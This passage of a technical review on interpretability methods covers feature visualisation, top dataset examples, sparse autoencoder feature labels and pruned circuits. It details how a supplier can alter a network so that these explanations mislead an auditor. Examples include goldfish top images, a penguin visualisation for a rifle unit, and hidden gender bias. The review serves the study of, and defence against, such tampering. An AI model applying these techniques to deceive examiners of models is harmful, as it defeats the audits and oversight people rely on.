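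In an audit, the supplier must hand over the network before the examiner chooses a method, which gives the examiner an advantage that this comparison leaves out. A supplier can prepare for every published method but not for an unannounced one. This makes fraud riskier, but a harmless-looking picture still isn't evidence that the unit is harmless, because the examiner cannot know which methods the supplier has anticipated.

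### Keeping the search close to photographs

A more lasting remedy would reduce the difference between search images and photographs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies the same weakness in LIME and SHAP, which also rely on unnatural inputs. If a visualisation method used only images that the network processes like photographs, a supplier could not make the network treat those images differently without also changing its ordinary behaviour.

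Many researchers still use searches without this property. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a layer's activity into many separate features. Its search starts from random noise and uses familiar regularisers. Choosing better units to visualise does not remove the weakness, because Bareeva and colleagues' rifle unit was also a direction, not a single neuron.

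The distributional method of Zhou and colleagues comes closer to the remedy. It gives no weight to images that never occur in nature, however strongly they activate the unit. A false response to images unlike any photograph would therefore not affect the result, provided that the generative model produces only natural images.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compares a synthetic image's activations with those of real photographs instead of maximising a unit's activation. For a unit that represents a class, the method records how strongly each channel in a few earlier layers responds across each photograph of that class. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations are distributed similarly. This discourages patterns that excite a unit strongly but never occur in photographs, including the repetitions typical of older visualisations. Each image takes about 40 seconds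 to produce.

A switch on a class unit should not affect such a picture, because the calculation compares activations only in earlier layers. For the same reason, the basic method ignores the class unit's own weights. It would show a feather for the feather class even if that unit had learned to respond to something else. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues take the unit itself into account by selecting the photograph patches that excite it most and using LRP to give more weight to the activations that contribute to its response. The resulting picture is more informative about the unit, but it is only as trustworthy as the real images used to make it.

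## Dataset examples: what the top of the ranking hides

An examiner who distrusts synthetic images can look at dataset examples instead. These are inputs the network might receive, but the examiner sees very few of them. The ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 photographs, so the ten that activate a unit most strongly are about eight in every million.

Kendall's rank correlation makes the scale easier to see. It takes every possible pair of photographs and subtracts the share of pairs that changed order from the share that kept it. Suppose a unit's top ten photographs drop to the very bottom of the ranking and all the others stay in order. Only pairs that include one of the ten change, and with N photographs the correlation is

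1 − 2 × 10(N − 10) / (N(N − 1)/2) ≈ 1 − 40/N ≈ 0.99997

The examiner now sees ten new photographs, although the rest of the ranking is the same. The top ten can also stay in place while more than a million photographs below them change places.

### One unit with three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the top of a ranking can mislead even in a network that nobody has altered. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, other Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from novels. BERT's last layer summarises a sentence in 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one unit. They then listed each unit's top ten sentences separately for each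 collection.

On Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were questions about what particular songs mean. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A reader who saw only one of these lists would have found a convincing label for the unit, but the other two lists would have contradicted it.

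To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences of 25 randomly chosen units. For comparison, they judged the top sentences for 33 random directions in the same layer and 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set was a random draw. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units and 14% of the random draws. On average, a unit showed 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

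The figure for the random directions was 82%. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent a single idea, yet its top sentences looked as meaningful as those of a real unit. A clear pattern among a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's 768 numbers which collection a sentence came from, so the collections occupy different regions of the 768-dimensional space. The sentences furthest in a given direction therefore differ in kind from one collection to another.

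The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers. If one question about a song is at the top of a list, other questions about songs are probably close behind it, even if the unit doesn't track songs in general. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more in lists with a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in lists without one (0.010). Both scores are low, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for most of the effect.

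A few unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 units. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of the Quora sentences.

The third cause is that people find patterns where there may be none. One annotator reported an average of 1.6 patterns per list and another 0.56.

Some units did behave consistently. The researchers divided each unit's activations into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. By chance, about 1.7% would do so in one collection and practically none in all four. BERT therefore has some directions with a stable meaning, but most trends found in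 one collection did not hold in all four.

This experiment tested only the last layer of one old model, and the researchers called for tests on images. But the reasoning also applies to photographs. Many of the top images for the curve detector 3b:379 show clocks, and a collection without clocks could not have revealed this. Anyone who chooses the collection can therefore influence what a unit seems to mean without changing the network.

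### Weaker activations

Even within a single collection, the top images may not represent what a unit usually does. In the ResNet-50 that Oikarinen and Weng studied, the top tenth of the images accounted for less than a third of a channel's effect on the network. The share was 12% in the first convolutional layer and 39% in the last group of layers, so top images are a better guide to late units than to early ones.

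Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit with a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to all its activations. For the channel that responds strongly to snow and skiing, the description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. A second model then predicts the unit's activations from the description alone. When they replaced the real activations with these predictions, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

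*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) matched concepts to different ranges of activation in 100 random units of a ResNet18. As the range extended further down from the top, colours made up a larger share of the matching concepts and scenes a smaller share. The description of a unit therefore depended on where the researcher set the cutoff for a strong activation.

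Units in language models can behave similarly. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded how units in a Llama model respond to news items about world affairs, sport, business and technology. In the units most strongly associated with a topic, each topic tended to produce its own range of activations. Unit 2587 responded to business news, such as a bank buying another firm's capital markets division, near the middle of its range. Items near the upper edge were about chip design and database software, while those near the lower edge leaned towards world affairs. Someone who saw only the strongest examples could think the unit responds just to technology.

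The researchers also tested whether the bands affect the model's output. For each topic they defined a band as the average activation plus or minus some number of standard deviations, and suppressed the unit only when its activation fell in that band. This removed the chosen topic and did much less damage to the others than switching off the whole unit, with a difference of up to 25 percentage points. In units with a weaker connection to the topics, however, the bands overlapped heavily, so the size of an activation is weak evidence of the topic.

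### Labels that language models write from examples

Most recent work of this kind concerns features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations x of one layer of a larger model. It computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping nearly all the numbers in f at zero. Each number in f is the activation of one feature, which makes a feature a unit in the sense used here. The hope is that each will stand for one concept, unlike the polysemantic neurons of the original model.

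*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore show a language model passages that activate a feature and ask it for a short label. A second language model then uses the label to predict whether new passages will activate the feature. Nobody has a correct label to compare with, and the two models may miss the same things.

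The choice of examples affects the label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels written from the top examples were often concise and specific but failed to cover the feature's weaker activations. Labels written from examples across the whole range covered more but could become too vague to be useful. The usual tests can hide the poor coverage of labels written from the top examples because they also draw heavily on those examples, so a label that describes only the strongest activations can still score well.

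*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a news classifier feature that activates most strongly on passages about nuclear weapons. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, well below the maximum, the feature responds to passages about troops sent to Afghanistan and Iraq, an attack reported in the Israeli media, and a threat from Pakistan. The label "military threats" would therefore describe more of what the feature does than "nuclear weapons", which is correct for the top of the list.

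Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that a public database had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to one programming language, Dart. Writing new text from a label and measuring the activation can catch errors in labels that seem plausible. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had earlier tested labels that GPT-4 wrote for individual neurons, and found that neurons chosen by those labels mostly had no more influence on the relevant behaviour than a random baseline.

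### Similar text that leaves the feature silent

Activating examples, however well chosen, only show when a feature responds. A feature whose examples are all harmful requests might still fail to respond to half of the harmful requests the network receives.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features activate on text similar to their examples, without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages, ten from the top of the activation range and five from elsewhere in it, and had a language model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of these new passages that activated it. Most features had high sensitivity, but of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

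Poor imitations could have produced the same result, so human judges compared the new passages with the originals without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it, so the failures were mainly due to the features.

One known cause is that a broad feature can fail to activate when a narrower one activates instead. A mathematics feature, for instance, may not respond to algebra if another feature does. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These figures exclude rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the features sampled in the largest autoencoders.

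Even the top-ranked examples can mislead, because a feature may respond more strongly to text that isn't in the dataset. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a model wrote texts intended to activate 512 features of a large autoencoder. For 31% of the features, the best of eight attempts produced a higher activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For another 11%, none of the texts activated the feature, so generated examples cannot always replace real ones.

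A feature's maximum activation sometimes has nothing to do with meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" that reaches its listed maximum of 156 only on the marker the model places at the start of every text. Other features in the same paper respond to more than 90% of all tokens, so a list of ten examples for them is almost arbitrary.

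### How far the scores depend on the sample

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared top examples across collections by eye. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how the scores of automated labels change with the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the label and the wording of the label, and compared these effects with that of changing the type of autoencoder. On both language models and for all four scoring methods, these choices together affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For one scoring method on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

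Under three of the four scoring methods, a researcher who picked the ten best-labelled features would have picked almost entirely different ones after a new random draw from the same corpus. Average scores hardly changed and the wording of the labels stayed similar, so comparing either would not have revealed the problem.

Some variation between corpora is legitimate, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, where it has little to respond to. This cannot easily explain why the rankings also disagreed between two general collections of web text. Van der Ben and colleagues measured only whether the scores are consistent, and a consistent score could still be wrong.

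Kim and colleagues try to distinguish bad labels from bad features. Three language models label each feature independently, and a researcher checks where their labels and several scores agree. A better label would help when the current one misses a spelling pattern or context that the examples share. But if the examples have nothing in common, or two features divide one concept arbitrarily, the problem is in the autoencoder and no label can be right. Agreement is useful evidence, but three models given the same unrepresentative examples can produce the same wrong label.

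### Units that respond to something missing

Top examples also fail to show that a unit responds more strongly when something is absent. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs a negative weight from whatever detects the concept, and another source of activation for the concept to reduce.

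They begin with a motion detector modelled on one in the fruit fly. Let L be the amount of movement from left to right in a short clip, and R the amount from right to left. The detector computes ReLU(L − R). Compare it with a simpler unit that outputs L:

| Clip | L | R | ReLU(L − R) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both directions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right to left only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

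A clip of movement from left to right excites both units as much as any clip can. An examiner who sees only that clip cannot tell that one of the units stops responding when something also moves from right to left. Before the ReLU step, that unit's value, L − R, is lowest, at −1, for movement from right to left, which shows that this movement suppresses the unit.

Hesse and colleagues then trained a very small network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. The top examples for the "no green pixel" output contained red and blue pixels, because these supplied the activation that green would have reduced. Green appeared in the image patches that excited the output least.

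To look for the same effect in ImageNet classifiers, they took the 100 photographs that activated each unit in a late layer most strongly and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each one. The table gives the average activation for three networks, the last of which is a vision transformer.

| Network | Unaltered photographs | With a random patch | With a patch that excites the unit strongly | With a patch that excites the unit least |
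|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

A random patch had little effect, so covering a corner does not explain the drop. In VGG19, the least exciting patches removed more than two thirds of the activation, although what had excited the unit was still largely visible. The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. It was not necessarily large in each of them, and the transformer's average activation fell only slightly further than with a random patch. In ResNet-50, the effect was pronounced in the first and last groups of layers but much smaller in between.

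These units seem to help distinguish similar classes. One channel that matters for recognising Border Collies responds to features of that breed and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The researchers chose such examples by hand, which may make the channels look more clear-cut than they are.

Correcting a biased network can also leave part of the bias in place if the correction overlooks what the network infers from a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared next to a coloured patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The share of the attribution map that fell on the patch dropped from 40% to 8%, and accuracy on photographs without patches rose from 51% to 77%. But when the researchers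 placed patches next to malignant lesions, the network recognised only 17% of them, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Correcting for this as well raised that figure to 43%. It also raised accuracy on photographs without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

The remedy for dataset examples is to look at the bottom of the ranking too. The ranking has to use values from before the ReLU, because the ReLU outputs zero both for a unit that the image suppresses and for one it doesn't affect. One ranking finds both ends, so this takes little extra computation.

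### Replacing the top images of a whole layer

All these errors occur in networks that nobody has manipulated. A supplier can also change which images rank highest. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, demonstrated this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, by altering its weights.

In one altered version of the network, other photographs replaced the original top images of the units in the last convolutional layer. In another, photographs of goldfish were among the top images for many units. Of ten units picked at random, eight had at least one goldfish among their top images, and for six of them most of the top five were goldfish. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in both versions, to 56.2% in the first and 56.3% in the second.

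This is possible because the network's answer depends on many units together. Completely switching off one channel lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 0.2 points. A network can therefore classify photographs nearly as well even if individual units' responses change considerably, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what any one unit does.

The researchers used two measures of how much the units had changed. The first, Kendall's correlation between the old and new rankings, averaged 0.53 when other photographs replaced the top images and 0.65 with the goldfish. This means that about 77% and 83% of pairs of photographs kept their order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The second measure uses CLIP, the network that compares images. It takes the similarity of the old top images to one another, subtracts their similarity to the new ones, and divides the result by the typical similarity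 between the top images of different units. This gave 0.25 with the other photographs and 0.15 with the goldfish. A value near zero would mean that the new top images showed much the same things as the old ones.

Nanfack and colleagues read the goldfish result as evidence that the units kept much of their behaviour even though their top images no longer showed it. That is a fair reading, but the correlation of 0.65 means that the ranking also changed far below the top, since replacing ten photographs need not lower the correlation below 0.99997. In a trial on a single channel, the correlation was −0.03, so that channel had lost its old ranking entirely, yet the network's accuracy fell by only 0.04 points. These results partly support Bareeva and colleagues, who argue that a unit whose top photographs change has probably lost its old function. They also show that one unit can lose its function,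 or a whole layer can change considerably, without harming the network as a whole.

Earlier layers were harder to alter. In the first convolutional layer, the correlation stayed at 0.68 and the CLIP measure reached only 0.04. Early units respond to colours and edges that later layers depend on, so there is less scope to change them. A similar alteration worked on EfficientNet, a more modern network, where the correlation in one late layer was 0.50.

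### Checking whether the old behaviour has moved

If two units swapped roles, all the top images of both would change, but an examiner would still find the old images under the other unit. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem. They checked for it by searching the altered network's other units for the closest match to each original unit.

Some units resemble one another even in an unaltered network, so the researchers divided the similarity of this match by that of the closest match in the original network. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the behaviour had moved. With Kendall's correlation, the average ratios were 0.05 for the replaced images and 0.01 for the goldfish; with CLIP, both were 0.96. One of the hardest cases was unit 193. Its old top images resembled those of unit 163 after the alteration, but they had resembled those of unit 90 just as closely before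 it.

The researchers concluded that little behaviour had moved, but said their measures may be imperfect. The check also compares only single units, so it could miss behaviour that had spread over a combination of units. An examiner would find that behaviour only by looking at directions.

An examiner can notice such an alteration in several ways, none of which requires the original network. If many unrelated units in a layer all show goldfish, that is suspicious. Fresh photographs help somewhat, because the original top images stayed at the top more often among the validation images than among the training images, though goldfish rose to the top in both. Since most pairs of images kept their order, photographs from the middle of the ranking may still show what a unit used to do. A supplier who expected these checks could try to make a less conspicuous change.

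### A bias that fades from the pictures

The last test concerned an examiner who looks for gender bias in a unit's top images but has no photographs labelled by gender. Nanfack and colleagues chose 200 units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer whose automatically generated descriptions mentioned people, then altered the network so that these units looked less biased.

The measure of gender bias in the top images is their balance, the number of images from the less common gender divided by the number from the more common one. A balance of 1 means equal numbers, and 0 means only one gender appears. After the alteration, fewer units had a low balance and more had a high one. The balance of unit 800's top 30 images almost doubled.

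They measured the bias of the network's answers in two ways. The first is the difference between genders in how often the network gives a certain answer. The second is the same difference, counting only people for whom that answer is correct. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Answer | Difference among all people: before | After | Difference where the answer is correct: before | After |
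|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | 3.38 | 3.14 | 76.92 | 73.07 |
| Bridegroom | 2.67 | 1.90 | 12.34 | 12.34 |
| Scuba diver | 0.28 | 0.24 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Accuracy rose from 56.45% to 56.56%. The network still recognised baseball players of one gender far better than those of the other, but this was less visible in the pictures.

Looking further down the ranking would not have solved the problem here. The researchers also compared the whole distribution of each unit's activations for the two genders, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap, at any activation level, between the shares of the two groups that fall below that level. The distance also shrank drastically. The bias presumably reached the output through other units or combinations of units. An examiner could still detect it without any picture of a unit, by labelling a sample of photographs by gender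 and comparing the network's answers for the two groups.

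## Whether pairing synthetic images with natural examples makes them reliable

A supplier can make a unit's feature visualisation show something false, and can also change which photographs rank highest for that unit. Olah and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues, and Bareeva and colleagues still advise looking at both, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

Synthetic images are unlike the network's usual inputs, and photographs contain much besides what excites the unit. For the curve detector 3b:379, the synthetic image shows a curve, which explains why many of the top photographs show clocks, and the photographs confirm that the unit responds to curves in real scenes. If either picture were false, it should be inconsistent with the other, giving the examiner a reason to investigate.

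Pairing synthetic images with natural examples works only if the two methods rarely fail together. Suppose each method misleads the examiner about 10% of units. If the failures are unrelated, both methods mislead about only 1% of units, and even then the two pictures will seldom suggest the same wrong answer. If the failures always coincide, that figure stays at 10% and the second picture adds nothing. Experiments on manipulated networks give some idea of how often a supplier could make the failures coincide, and with what drawbacks.

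### New photographs beside an old synthetic image

When Nanfack and colleagues changed the top photographs of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the units' feature visualisations hardly changed. One unit's visualisation still suggested cats, although most of the unit's top photographs now showed goldfish. The most common difference was a gradual variation across the image, on top of the original pattern. Nanfack and colleagues suspect that the variation is gradual because the alteration mainly affected a late layer, which works on a much reduced version of the image.

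An examiner who compared the synthetic image with the goldfish photographs would notice that something was wrong, but could not tell which to believe. The synthetic image better showed what the unit did before it was altered, but the goldfish were genuine examples too, because they excited the altered unit more than other photographs did.

Nanfack and colleagues found that a unit's top photographs can change almost independently of its synthetic image, which they consider worrying for anyone who relies on the photographs. They warn against concluding that synthetic images are harder to manipulate, because they had not tried to manipulate them. They take the result as a sign that a network's many weights allow more functions, and more manipulations, than one might expect.

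For comparison, the 2024 version of this work also reports what happened when Nanfack and colleagues trained AlexNet further without trying to change any pictures. The correlation between each unit's old and new rankings averaged 0.969, so about 98% of pairs of photographs kept their order. After the manipulations, only 77% and 83% of pairs did, so further training alone explains little of the change.

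### A false synthetic image beside genuine photographs

The manipulation by Bareeva and colleagues had the opposite result. It made the feature visualisation for a ResNet-50's wolf-spider unit resemble a Dalmatian, and the one for a weapon detector's rifle unit show a penguin. But the nine test photographs that most activated each unit had largely the same subjects as before. An examiner who saw a synthetic penguin beside photographs of rifles would know something was wrong.

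To measure how far the rankings had changed, Bareeva and colleagues compared each unit's top 100 photographs before and after. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of photographs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 that share s photographs contain 200 − s different ones, so

J = s / (200 − s)

The coefficient was 0.84 for the rifle unit and 0.56 for the wolf-spider unit, which means that about 91 and 72 of their top 100 photographs stayed the same. Two unrelated rankings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would usually have none of their top 100 in common.

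Some turnover in the spider unit's list is unsurprising. The validation set has only 50 photographs of each class, so at least half of any top 100 must come from other classes. The order among those photographs is probably easier to change.

The top of the list is more of a concern. No penguin appeared among the rifle unit's top 100, but the photograph that activated the altered spider unit most strongly was of a Dalmatian. Someone who compared the feature visualisation with only the strongest photograph would have seen a Dalmatian in both and taken the match as confirmation of the visualisation. The unit's AUROC of 1.00 does not rule this out, because one non-spider photograph ranked above all 50 spiders lowers it by only 1/49,950, or 0.00002.

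The check therefore depends on looking at enough photographs. In some of the other networks that Bareeva and colleagues manipulated, the top nine photographs changed substantially. They report that a broader sample from the top of the ranking often, but not always, recovered the original concept.

The check also needs labelled test images that resemble the training data, which may be hard to find for rare or sensitive subjects. If an auditor's collection contains no rifles, the rifle unit's top photographs will show whatever comes closest, which may not obviously clash with the penguin. An auditor also lacks the original network, so they cannot calculate the overlap between the old and new lists and can only judge whether the two pictures match.

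More fundamentally, this manipulation was detected because it was designed to preserve the unit's responses to photographs. A supplier who cares only about the network's final answers need not preserve those responses.

### Both kinds of picture changed at once

Geirhos and colleagues warned that even pairing synthetic images with natural examples may fail, but their evidence came from manipulating only the dataset examples. That leaves the synthetic images mostly unchanged, so the two visibly don't match. Nanfack and colleagues provided more direct evidence in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* by manipulating both.

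They altered AlexNet so that most units in a layer ended up with the same feature visualisation and the same top photographs, neither of which resembled the originals. Accuracy fell from 56.52% to 56.0% when they altered the fifth and last convolutional layer, and to 55.7% when they altered the fourth. For the fifth layer, they also checked each class separately and found the loss spread over most classes, so no single class would have revealed the alteration.

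Larger networks were no safer. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.62% for a ResNet-50, from 76.9% to 76.52% for a DenseNet-201, and from 82.284% to 82.27% for a ResNet-152. As with altered dataset examples, such small losses are possible because the network's answer depends on many units together.

The table compares these results with the manipulations that changed one kind of picture.

| Altered units | Feature visualisation | Dataset examples | What the units still did | Accuracy before and after |
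|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | Nearly the same | Goldfish for many units | Kept 83% of pairs of photographs in order | 56.5%, 56.3% |
| ResNet-50, wolf-spider unit | Like a Dalmatian | 72 of the top 100 the same | Separated wolf spiders from other images | 76.1%, 75.1% |
| Weapon detector, rifle unit | Penguin | 91 of the top 100 the same | Separated rifles from other images | 99.3%, 98.0% (other weapons) |
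| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | New | New | Kept 87% of pairs in order | 56.5%, 56.0% |
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional layer | New | New | Kept 36% of pairs in order | 56.5%, 55.7% |

The last two rows need different interpretations. In the fifth layer, Kendall's correlation between the old and new rankings averaged 0.746, so the units had kept most of their behaviour. Yet the synthetic images and the natural examples both showed something else. An examiner who took the match between them as confirmation would have been wrong about what these units mostly do.

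In the fourth layer the correlation was −0.276, so more pairs of photographs had reversed their order than had kept it. The correlation in the ResNet-50 layer was similar, at −0.377. These units had changed so much that their new pictures may be partly accurate. If a unit that used to respond to wheels now responds to buildings, pictures of buildings describe it correctly.

The correlation of 0.746 also needs some caution because it counts every pair of photographs equally, and most pairs rank far below the photographs people inspect. The units' strong responses could have changed more than the correlation suggests. Further training without any manipulation gave a correlation of 0.969, so the change under manipulation was far from negligible.

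How different a unit's old and new top photographs look does not reliably indicate how much the unit has changed. The difference in what the photographs show, as measured by CLIP, was larger in the fifth layer (0.364) than in the fourth (0.282), although the fifth layer's rankings had changed far less.

Bareeva and colleagues doubt that this method changes only the explanation, and they had little success with it on their wolf-spider unit. The unit still separated wolf spiders from other images, but the network lost at least seven percentage points of accuracy. The similarity between the feature visualisation and the Dalmatian photograph barely changed, from 0.53 before to 0.53 and 0.54 afterwards with two settings.

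This task was harder than the one Nanfack and colleagues had attempted, because it required a chosen picture for a single output unit. The test also used a competing method, with settings taken mostly from experiments on other layers. Still, the result suggests that changing both the synthetic image and the natural examples for one chosen unit, while preserving what the unit does, is harder than the results for whole layers imply.

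Alterations to whole layers are easy to notice, because an examiner who opened a handful of units would see nearly the same picture each time. In both AlexNet layers, the average similarity between the feature visualisations of different units was about 0.98, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 when Nanfack and colleagues had manipulated only the dataset examples. The experiments show that two matching pictures can both mislead, but not that a supplier could do this without being noticed.

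### Two searches for the same maximum

Even if no supplier has manipulated the network, a match between the synthetic image and the natural example is weaker evidence than it seems. Activation maximisation and dataset search maximise the same function and differ only in the images they search, so using both still shows only where that function is highest.

Two units can have identical activations on every image that activates either of them at 0.9 or more, yet differ in any way on all other images. For example, one might give 0.8 for dogs and the other 0. If the synthetic image and the top ten photographs all have activations of at least 0.9, and the search for the synthetic image finds the true maximum, the examiner gets the same pictures for both units. A match between the synthetic and real images therefore cannot show whether the unit responds to dogs.

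The same could happen with the ordinary ResNet-50 channel that responds to snow and, more weakly, to dog-like animals. A feature visualisation of snow would match photographs of skiers perfectly, but neither would show the weaker response to dogs. Both methods also miss whatever suppresses a unit.

Agreement between synthetic images and natural examples rules out some errors, such as mistaking unit 3b:379 for a clock detector. It is also evidence against manipulations that change only one of the two, such as the switch and the silent units of Geirhos and colleagues. The strength of this evidence depends on who supplied the network, because a supplier who knows that an auditor will compare the images has an incentive to make them match.

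Disagreement between a synthetic image and natural examples is more informative than agreement, but it does not prove tampering. For a polysemantic unit such as 4e:55, a synthetic cat could appear beside photographs of cars without any manipulation. The two can also differ because the dataset lacks whatever the unit responds to most. Since someone could have altered either one, there is no general rule for which to trust.

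The examiner can decide between the two candidates by testing the unit on new photographs of both, which would have exposed the altered rifle unit. Photographs from the middle of the ranking may also help, since most pairs of photographs kept their order in AlexNet's fifth layer even when the synthetic images and natural examples had both changed.

### What pruned circuits still revealed

Another option is to examine circuits, which are sets of connected units in a network that together carry out some function, such as detecting curves. This evidence does not depend on finding the images that activate a unit most. Nanfack and colleagues tested whether circuits would expose a network in which both the synthetic images and the natural examples had changed.

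They found the circuits by pruning, which means removing the weights that matter least to one chosen unit. In a convolutional network, the pieces to remove are kernels, the small grids of weights that connect a channel to a channel in the next layer. Each kernel gets a score:

score = the average of |w × ∂f/∂w| over the weights w in the kernel

Here f is the chosen unit's activation, and the product roughly estimates how much f would change if w were zero. The method keeps the kernels with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The remaining network is the circuit, which should give nearly the same activations as the complete network on the training images. Researchers usually draw a circuit as a diagram with a feature visualisation for each channel.

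In one of these diagrams, Nanfack and colleagues showed the four most important channels in each layer before unit 37 in AlexNet's fifth layer. The manipulation had completely changed the unit's own feature visualisation, but at least half of these channels in each layer were the same as before, and most of those had similar visualisations. For ten randomly chosen units, the ranking of kernels by score also remained strongly correlated with the original ranking. An examiner could therefore still find many of the earlier channels that led to the unit.

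When the researchers pruned more heavily, keeping only 30% of the weights, the unit's feature visualisation again largely resembled the original. The manipulation had apparently relied on weights that contribute little to the unit's ordinary responses, and pruning removed them.

This suggests a test that does not require the original network. An examiner could visualise a unit at several levels of pruning and check whether the picture turns into a different one. But circuits imitated their units well mainly when more than half of the weights remained, so a circuit with 30% of the weights is a rough substitute for its unit. Its picture might change in an unmanipulated network too, and the examiner would need to know how much change to expect there before treating a change as suspicious.

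### Circuits that someone has altered

Nanfack and colleagues then showed that a supplier can also change the circuits. They altered which channels in the earlier layers ranked as important for a chosen unit, while the unit's feature visualisation and behaviour stayed largely the same. They did this separately for ten units in each of AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, with practically no loss of accuracy.

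The original circuit diagram for one unit in the fifth layer suggested that the unit detects circular objects with a vertical axis, because some of the earlier channels seemed to respond to circular outlines and another to vertical lines. After the alteration, the diagram contained mostly different channels and emphasised circular outlines more. Both diagrams looked plausible, so someone who saw only the second would have had no reason to doubt it.

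In the version published in 2026, Nanfack and colleagues report that the correlation between the old and new kernel scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6. They conclude that circuits are not robust to manipulation either.

It is less clear that the new circuits are false. The pruned circuits in the altered networks reproduced their units' activations about as well as those in the original network did. The new circuits may therefore correctly describe a network that now computes the same result in a different way. In that case, the experiment shows that a unit's behaviour does not determine its circuit. This is a problem for anyone who treats the circuit as the only possible explanation of that behaviour, but it does not show that the examiner is wrong about the network being examined.

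Changing many circuits together was harder. When Nanfack and colleagues altered 30 circuits in the fourth layer at once, accuracy fell to 55.83% and the manipulation was less effective. At least one circuit changed only marginally. An examiner who compares the circuits of many units is therefore harder to mislead than one who studies a single diagram, at least with the method they tested.

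## Evidence from networks that nobody has altered

Researchers who study unaltered networks have reason to worry only if feature visualisations mislead there too. Geirhos and colleagues investigated this by comparing how an ordinary network processes synthetic images and photographs. Other researchers have tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what a unit will do.

### Following a picture through the network

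Geirhos and colleagues' switch sends photographs along one path through the network and search images along another. They wanted to know whether unaltered networks do something similar. They reasoned that if the feature visualisation for a cat class explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do, such as a unit that responds to paws.

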